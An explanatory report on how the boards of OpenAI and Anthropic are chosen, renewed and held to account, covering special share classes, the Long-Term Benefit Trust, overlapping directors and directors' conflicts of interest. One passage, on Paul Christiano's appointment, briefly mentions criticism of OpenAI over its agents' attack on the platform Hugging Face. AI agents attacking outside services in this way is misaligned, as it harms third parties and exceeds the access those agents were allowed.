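# How the boards of nonprofit- and trust-controlled AI labs are chosen, renewed and held to account

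## What a board does, and why some AI labs built unusual ones

A board of directors is the small group that holds final legal authority over a corporation. Directors rarely run the business. They choose the chief executive, set that person's pay, question management's plans and accounts, and can dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence. In most large companies the shareholders choose the directors, so the board answers to the people whose money is at stake.

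OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, deliberately limited investors' power to choose the board. A charity controls OpenAI, and the charity's directors choose their own successors. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of the directors. Both companies raise enormous sums from investors while asking them to accept that other people will supervise the chief executive on the public's behalf. How well this works depends heavily on who those people are, how they got their seats and who can remove them.

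### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of a person who manages money or power for someone else. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to decide as attentively as a prudent person would. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith in the corporation's interest rather than their own, so they may not, for example, vote for a contract that secretly enriches a director. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, courts treat oversight as part of loyalty, so directors who make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board breach their duty even if none of them profits. Courts otherwise presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest made an honest business judgment, and seldom second-guess it.

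Who directors owe their duties to depends on the kind of organisation. In an ordinary company, they owe them to the corporation and its shareholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

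Directors of a charity owe their loyalty to its purpose, and they may not take a share of what it earns. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, says its directors must weigh the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit written into its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

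The balancing requirement gives a board wide discretion. It could delay a product for safety or release it for revenue, and in most cases it could defend either choice. Experts who spoke to ABC News similarly complained that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting anyone. There is also little experience to draw on, because few PBCs have publicly traded shares. Those that do include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all of them are far smaller than the AI companies.

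Shareholders of a PBC also keep their usual control over its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of its own design, notes that shareholders elect directors, can remove them, can sue them for breach of duty, and often pay them in stock. All of these push directors toward the shareholders' financial interests. PBC status allows directors to put the public first on some occasions, but it does not give the public a vote in choosing them.

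### Charities, and the attorney general

A charity has no shareholders, and nobody can sell it for personal profit. Some charities have members who elect the directors. Many have none, and their sitting directors choose their own successors, an arrangement called a self-perpetuating board. This protects the mission from anyone who might want to buy the charity, but it also means that no electorate can vote out a board that drifts from the mission or becomes too attached to its chief executive.

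State law fills part of the gap through the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries because they are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to go to court themselves. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI because the charity operates there.

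An attorney general can investigate a charity and sue when its directors misuse its assets, but does not pick the directors or approve their everyday decisions. Close supervision is expensive, and few charities will ever get as much attention as OpenAI did over its latest restructuring. Delaware's review took more than a year, and the state's Department of Justice hired independent counsel and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help with it.

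### OpenAI in three steps

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Lawfare quotes a May 2025 letter in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, admits that the founders did not really know how anyone would build or use AGI.

The second step came in 2019, when OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* defines this as a for-profit company that limits investors' returns, and links the change to Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion. Anything above the limit was to go to the charity. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary, so investors could buy a claim on its profits but not a vote on who sat on the board. Most of the work moved to the subsidiary.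 The charity's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) free of the charity's control. In exchange, the charity would receive equity to spend on separate projects (Future of Life Institute, 2026). OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract investment. In April 2025 opponents published a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Weiss (2026) counts three Nobel laureates among the signatories. The following month the charity's chairman announced that the charity would keep control of the business.

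The third step, in October 2025, was therefore a compromise. OpenAI Group, a new PBC, took over the business. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of shares (Class N), and it can also remove them. Microsoft received a 27% stake, and the deal lifted an old restriction on raising capital, as Fortune reported. In return for not opposing the deal, the two attorneys general obtained commitments, which California set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware attached to a statement of no objection (together, the 2025 agreements). Under one commitment, OpenAI Group's directors must set aside the usual PBC balancing of interests on safety and security questions and consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Their duty on those questions is much like that of a charity's directors.

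### Anthropic

Anthropic is a PBC, not a nonprofit, and no charity controls it. Its shares trade on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion of stock. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds its own class of shares (Class T), which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors, so Anthropic has a self-perpetuating body too, one level above its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) compares this to how a hospital's directors renew themselves. Shareholders elect the remaining directors, but under the terms of the listing a company that belongs to the co-founders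 casts 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so people who bought shares in the offering can vote but cannot win unless the founders agree with them.

### Why the founders did this

OpenAI was founded on the idea that a lab that owed nobody a financial return could put the public first. Its charter still describes its primary fiduciary duty as one to humanity. Anthropic has published a longer argument that starts from externalities, which are a deal's effects on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public can't, so it has no way to charge for the risks it bears. The larger those risks, the worse ordinary corporate governance will serve the public, and Anthropic thinks AI may create larger ones than any earlier technology, before law and custom have caught up. Since PBC status only permits directors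 to consider these effects, Anthropic wanted someone with power over the directors who would expect them to do so.

Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events, not daily business. One such event would be a moment when careful testing of a dangerous model would make the company fall behind its competitors. Much of the reasoning depends on the founders' belief, described by Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

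Critics challenge that premise most strongly because staying in front costs so much. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal designs of Alphabet (Google's parent, a conventional company), OpenAI (which has changed form more than once) and Anthropic (a PBC with a trust). All three profess to benefit humanity, but she argues that when this aim conflicts with financial interests, all three end up favouring the financial interests. She attributes this to their need for capital. Training and running AI systems takes ever more money, and a company that must keep raising it has to keep investors content, regardless of the commitments in its charter. Even Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

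OpenAI's history fits this account rather well, since each change in its legal structure gave investors more. It began with no investors, then took on investors whose returns were capped, and now has investors who own stock in a public benefit corporation. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* adds that OpenAI has dropped from its mission statement the promise to be "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors.

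But the failure of OpenAI's December 2024 plan counts against a claim as strong as "any tension". OpenAI's leaders wanted to free the business from the charity and said that investment depended on it. Delaware's attorney general attributes their retreat to prompting from her office and California's, which suggests that outside supervisors did more than the board to cause it. The attorneys general could step in because OpenAI was a charity, so its legal form mattered, though not quite in the way the founders had imagined. Anthropic has no charity in its structure and therefore no supervisor of the same kind.

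Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the charge on the day of the listing. He promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a board exists partly for times when keeping such a promise becomes expensive, and the promise is little evidence of what will happen then.

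Other critics think the designers guarded against the wrong people. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that the technology industry around a privately held AI company may be a greater threat than its shareholders, and that weakening shareholders does nothing to reduce that threat. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a threat by most of the staff to leave for Microsoft undid the decision.

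Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that "self-appointed mission guardians" may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a self-perpetuating group of independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it enabled the Israeli licensee to keep selling the ice cream in perpetuity. The directors' decision had led to the outcome they opposed. Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in the same way, since several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. Two cases cannot establish much of a pattern, and whether OpenAI became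 less safe as a result is a guess. But the Ben & Jerry's case suggests that independence from investors may not be enough for a board to protect its mission.

### Who appoints, who removes, who can see

Judging whether a board is independent or accountable requires knowing who appoints the directors, who can remove them, and who can see what they do. These may be different people. Shareholders in an ordinary listed company elect directors, can vote them out, and learn a fair amount from the reports that securities law requires. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance but does not appoint any of its directors. Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove directors and may ask the company for information, though it may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

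Having one of these powers without another limits what a person can do. A trustee with the power to remove a director would have no reason to use it if they never heard about an alarming test result. An official who heard about the result but had no say over who sits on the board would have to persuade the board or go to court.

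## How OpenAI's directors are chosen, and how far its two boards overlap

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation choose their own successors and the directors of OpenAI Group. They have chosen mostly from among themselves for OpenAI Group's board, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve on both boards.

### How the Foundation fills its own seats

OpenAI had to file the charity's bylaws when it registered with California's attorney general, so an early version is public. Under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the charity's only members are its directors, each for as long as they serve on the board. The members elect the directors, so the sitting directors choose the board.

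Electing a director takes a majority of the votes at a meeting, and the meeting is valid if a majority of the directors attend. The members can also act in writing, without a meeting or notice, if a majority of all members sign. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

The 2017 bylaws call for elections every year, but a director stays in office until a successor takes over, so a board that doesn't hold an election keeps its members. The rules on terms don't stop anyone from serving again. OpenAI has changed at least one of the bylaws' rules since 2017, because they limited the board to seven directors and it now has 11. It may have changed others. If the voting thresholds are still the same, six of the 11 directors can hold a meeting, and four of those six can fill a seat.

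The October 2025 restructuring did not change this process. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets no term length or term limit for either board, and it gives the attorney general no say in who joins.

### What Class N stock gives the Foundation

Only the Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI Group while it holds its Class N stock. Removal works differently, since California's memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but not its power to remove them.

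Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had opposed the original plan. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, which means three people on a board of nine. Some early coverage, such as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, said only the Foundation could remove directors.

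At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and all other shareholders about 47%. If each share carries one vote and dismissing a director requires two-thirds of all shares, the other shareholders would need the support of the Foundation or Microsoft. With Microsoft they would have about 74%, enough to overrule the Foundation, but the attempt would fail if holders of about 8% of the shares did not vote.

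Later fundraising has probably shrunk the Foundation's share. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May 2026 that the whole company was valued at $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, which would make it about 23%. If Microsoft's stake shrank in proportion, Microsoft's support would still be necessary.

Shareholders who won a vote to remove a director would not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can appoint directors. The campaigners still worry that investors could remove the directors who care most about the mission, and a director who knows this may be more reluctant to upset investors. That seems a real drawback, but a modest one as long as the Foundation can keep refilling the seats.

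The memorandum also protects Class N stock from dilution. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of it, to create most kinds of new shares that would vote on directors, or to amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that especially harms the Class N holder. It needs the same approval to sell the company or change its stated mission. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide to give up the stock.

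### Who sits on the two boards

| Director | Joined the Foundation's board | Background | OpenAI Group board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2015; left November 2023, returned March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Chief executive of Sierra | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
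| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former Sony executive and lawyer | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | Observer, no vote |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | Yes |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and head of Nubank, a digital bank | Yes |
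| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chairman and chief executive of BNY, a custody bank | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Observer, no vote |

Two directors left in this period. Fidji Simo gave up her seat in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, resigned that November after his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein became public.

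In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) wrote that the bankers' arrival looked like preparation for selling shares to the public. Christiano's appointment met a requirement of the 2025 agreements, which gave OpenAI a year to add a second Foundation-only director alongside Kolter. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt a model's release. OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

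The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the agreements, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, since OpenAI was then facing criticism over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The motive is hard to know, but Christiano comes close to being the new director with safety expertise that the campaigners had asked for in 2025. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests.

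OpenAI could have met the condition and also reduced the overlap by having an existing director give up their seat at OpenAI Group. Instead the Foundation added a new director, having put two more people on both boards that summer. At the restructuring, eight directors sat on both boards and one sat only on the Foundation's. Now nine sit on both and two only on the Foundation's, so the Foundation-only share has risen from 11% to 18%. A year after the agreements, the *Report Card* still counted 11 directors and two exceptions.

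### What two votes out of 11 can do

If all 11 directors vote, a majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the nine directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Those nine can form a majority without them. The board that chose Christiano had ten members, and the same nine were among them. If the 2017 rules on removal still apply, those nine could also remove Kolter or Christiano without giving a reason.

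They have no vote at OpenAI Group. This matters most for dismissing the chief executive. In October 2025, OpenAI changed the requirement for dismissal from a simple majority of the charity's board to two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). That article summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it may leave out details in the bylaws.

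OpenAI Group has eight directors who are not employees. If the summary is right, the change is large, because dismissing Altman would take six of their votes and any three of them could block it.

A majority of the Foundation's board may be able to get around this by using Class N stock to remove the directors blocking a dismissal and appoint others, then leaving the vote to the new board. Six people would be enough if the Foundation decides such matters by simple majority, but at least four of them would have to be sitting OpenAI Group directors willing to remove their own colleagues. The process would also be slower and more public than a single vote, giving a chief executive time to rally support, which proved decisive in 2023.

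### Who counts as independent

Under California's memorandum, most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or a member of management, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors.

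The first part of the test is easy to check, and OpenAI passes it comfortably because Altman is the only director who works for the company. The second part is a matter of opinion, and OpenAI Group's own board decides whether its members' business interests are a problem.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point because, by its count, most of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business or interests in the sector. A breach would be hard to prove, however, because an outsider would have to show not only that a tie exists but that the board did not really make the judgment the memorandum calls for, or made it in bad faith. In September 2026 the campaigners asked OpenAI to clarify which directors it considers independent and what standard its board applies. They also found no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

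Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on what they owe to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. It may well help a conscientious director notice when the two roles conflict, but it is a little odd for an officer of the business to teach the charity's directors how to be loyal to the charity.

### Directors' outside interests

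The most serious questions are about money that directors could make from OpenAI's deals. Many of the details came out in Musk's lawsuit, which sought Altman's removal. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether any director had behaved improperly.

According to the *Report Card*, which cites filings and press reports from the case, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman and D'Angelo both owned shares in Cerebras, as did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who is not a director. Altman also had a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. His holdings in roughly nine companies that did business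 with OpenAI came to more than $2 billion.

Other directors run companies that buy from OpenAI or work with it. Taylor's company, Sierra, is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

A director who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI spends more there, whether or not the price is good. A director who runs a customer benefits from low prices and early access to new models, and might lose out if the safety committee delayed a release. Owning part of a supplier seems more troubling, because the gain is personal and can be very large. D'Angelo's interest deserves particular attention because 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, lists him as a member of the safety committee.

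The *Report Card* calls the deals self-dealing, but owning shares in a supplier does not prove that. Companies routinely handle such conflicts by having the director disclose the interest and stay out of the decision, and the contract may still be a good one. The important questions are whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the decision on Cerebras, and whether people with no stake in the company checked the terms. The *Report Card*'s account of the deals mentions no recusals and includes no reply from OpenAI.

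OpenAI's general response to the lawsuit was that Musk's claims were sour grapes, meant to slow a competitor and help his own company, xAI. That may describe his motives fairly, but it does not explain how the board handled Cerebras. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict of interest policy.

The OpenAI Foundation did announce a recusal when it appointed Christiano. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, and in that job he will stay out of model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. The recusal protects the government from his ties to OpenAI but doesn't address the conflicts of directors who own OpenAI's suppliers or run its customers.

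The House Oversight Committee also opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### The argument over shared directors

OpenAI wanted the two boards to share directors to avoid fragmented governance, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*, published at the time of the restructuring. There are good reasons for this. The Foundation and OpenAI Group have the same mission, and a director who attends both boards hears about new models, spending and risks directly, while outsiders would depend on what management told them. The Foundation also has few staff of its own to keep directors informed. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive that September.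 Sharing directors also makes it less likely that the charity and the business will fight each other.

However, Christiano and Kolter are observers without a vote at OpenAI Group, which weakens the argument about information. Kolter can attend every meeting of its board and committees, and he receives the information that its directors regularly receive. If this is enough for the chair of the safety committee, it is hard to see why nine other people need a vote there to stay informed.

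Parent companies often put their own directors or executives on a subsidiary's board, usually without objection. The parent often owns the whole subsidiary, so their interests align. By contrast, investors other than the Foundation own about three-quarters of OpenAI Group, and the Group's directors have to consider those investors' interests on most questions.

The duties of directors who sit on both boards should match on safety and security, because OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on those issues. The duties can differ on almost everything else. For example, OpenAI Group has promised to give the Foundation staff, technology and other support free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides when the two disagree about how much is reasonable. Nine of the 11 directors making that decision would also be responsible for OpenAI Group, which has to provide the support.

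Not For Private Gain gives another example from June 2026, when the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have contributed through their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved the company's investors money. The campaigners also point to OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. If OpenAI's contribution came out of the Foundation's shares, the Foundation would bear the whole cost, whereas issuing new shares would spread it across all investors. A director on both boards would have to choose between the Foundation and the other investors, and the campaigners doubt that even a well-informed person acting in good faith could do this consistently.

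Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Deference is hard to prove from outside, since a board that agrees with the chief executive because he is right looks much like one that is afraid to argue. Weissman's claim now looks too strong, because Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

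Taylor's testimony in the same trial was less encouraging. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, he replied that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrow, and the Foundation doesn't run a laboratory, but his description leaves out its job of supervising the business, even though he chairs both boards.

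The campaigners also suggest that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, Class N stock may do little for the public and instead protect those directors from Microsoft and other large investors, who cannot replace them with candidates of their own. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers of this kind as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. The stock could protect the mission or the people in charge, depending on whether the Foundation's directors would ever use it against OpenAI Group's management. The overlap between the boards makes it less likely that they would.

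Even directors with no seat at OpenAI Group have some reason to care about its share price, because the Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes a warrant that entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This differs from Altman's stake in Helion because the Foundation's money is for charity. But a board that wanted to fund more medical research would still have a respectable reason to prefer growth to caution.

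### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI may sell shares to the public as soon as 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. Listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because new investors could buy shares without gaining any right to appoint directors if OpenAI Group left its Class N stock unchanged.

A listing's effect on removing directors is less clear. The Foundation could block a dismissal on its own only if it held more than a third of the votes, and it has never held that much of OpenAI Group. Each sale of new shares reduces its percentage further, so it would need more support from other shareholders to keep a director in office. But many small shareholders never vote, so if removal requires two-thirds of all shares, not just of those voted, a listing could make directors harder to remove.

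Listing OpenAI Group on a stock exchange might add less independence to its board than people expect. American exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a company when a single holder has more than half of the votes to elect directors. The Foundation has all of them, so OpenAI Group would probably qualify for the exemption. It would still need an independent audit committee, but the requirement for a mostly independent board would come mainly from the 2025 agreements. Securities law would help more with directors' outside interests, because a listed company must disclose significant transactions in which its directors have a stake and name the directors it considers independent.

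The larger risk is that OpenAI's bankers or investors ask for changes to Class N stock before they buy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers to appoint and remove directors, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would survive a listing. The Foundation would have to agree to any reduction in its rights, and give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice first. But nine of the 11 people voting on the change would also be directors of the company raising the money.

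## How Anthropic's trust chooses directors, and who chooses the trustees

At OpenAI, directors themselves choose the directors. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust fill four of the seven board seats, and the founders control the election of the other three. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the founders also appear able to overrule the Trust if enough employees side with them.

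### What Class T stock does

Anthropic created Class T stock in 2023, at the close of a fundraising round, and issued all of it to the Trust. The stock earns the Trust no money and generally lets it vote only on the directors it elects, known as the Class T directors.

The number of these directors started small, and Morley and colleagues describe it as "gradually increasing". Anthropic tied the increases to time elapsed and money raised, and promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The delay gave new trustees time to get to know the company before they controlled its board, but also left most of the early choices of directors to founders and investors.

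The Trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. By the time of Anthropic's listing, the Trust held a single Class T share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Other companies had special shares that elect most of the board before Anthropic did. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where shares held mostly by a family trust elect the majority of directors. But the family owns part of the newspaper and gains when it prospers, while Anthropic's trustees own none of the company.

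*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous guide to the company's charter, explains that the Trust also receives advance notice of certain events, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The guide assumes that the notice is meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

### Who sits on the board

Anthropic's board had six directors and an empty seat on 7 October 2026, six weeks before the listing.

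| Director | Background | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Anthropic's president | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders, mostly outside investors |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The Trust |
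| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | Kreps held the seat until May 2026 | The Trust |

For more than four months, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, leaving its directors with three of six votes and no majority. Under the charter in force that October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would usually have decided the matter if the Trust's directors had disagreed with the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the Class T directors a majority of the board's "authorized" members, which is true even when one of their seats is empty. The trustees may have taken that long because they were looking carefully for the right person.

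An earlier version of the charter also limited the Trust's directors. Certain decisions, listed in an agreement Anthropic kept private, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director the preferred shareholders elected. On a full board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved such a decision alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule by September 2026.

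Under the current design, the Trust may still lack full control of one of its four board seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls that seat "trickier" than the rest. Any real limit on the Trust's control of it would be serious, because the Trust's other three seats are a minority of the seven-member board.

The Trust's directors have important jobs. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. However, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the Trust elects most of the board, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. This is awkward, since the Trust has the power to elect most of the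 board because it is independent of management, and that power has made it easier for a senior executive to help choose board candidates.

### How the founders control the other three seats

Before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders. The share gives the founders their 50.1% of the votes, which they can also use on general shareholder matters other than elections. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts when the company issues more stock, so new investors cannot dilute it.

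Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally decide how the LLC votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the share alone. If the founders do not reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits its vote in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts control by seven Anthropic leaders with SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds most of the power. Sharing control among seven people is better than leaving it with one, but these seven left OpenAI together and have run Anthropic together since, so they may be less likely to challenge one another than directors who met on the board.

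The prospectus argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They also have a large financial stake in the company, the kind of interest the trustees were supposed to be free of. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, worth about $141 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

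If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders lose control 450 days later, when Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, and the Trust would keep its four seats as long as its Class T share existed. Until then, if only three founders remained and the same majority rule applied, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

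Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, which fits Anthropic's worry about dangerous people gaining control of its technology. They also make ordinary shareholders wait longer to replace directors who perform badly, which is why most large American companies have moved to annual elections.

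### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees choose new ones, but when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

The trustees have sensible reasons to consult the company about new trustees, since it can point out conflicts of interest and they need to work with its executives. But consultation also gives management a say in who becomes a trustee, and the trustees choose most of the directors who supervise management. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this matters, because it depends on whether the trustees would appoint someone the company didn't want.

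Trustees serve one-year terms, and only the other trustees vote on who fills them. A trustee can stay for several years, as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, has done since 2023. The short terms also give trustees an easy way to remove a colleague, by choosing somebody else when the term ends. Any power to dismiss a trustee mid-term would probably be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce that agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

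Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which rules out a stake in the company but not necessarily a fee for their work. A modest fixed fee would be a much smaller problem than shares, but a very large one could make a trustee reluctant to upset the colleagues who vote on their next term.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Global health leader | 2023 | Chair as of October 2026 |
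| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | Served until at least mid-2025 |
| Zach Robinson | Executive at effective altruism charities | 2023 | Served until at least mid-2025 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | Left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | Left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute |
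| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | June 2025 | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge and head of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | Left in 2026 to work for Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | – |

After Christiano left, the Trust had only three trustees for about 14 months. Kreps and Hastings joined the board in that period. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen each director.

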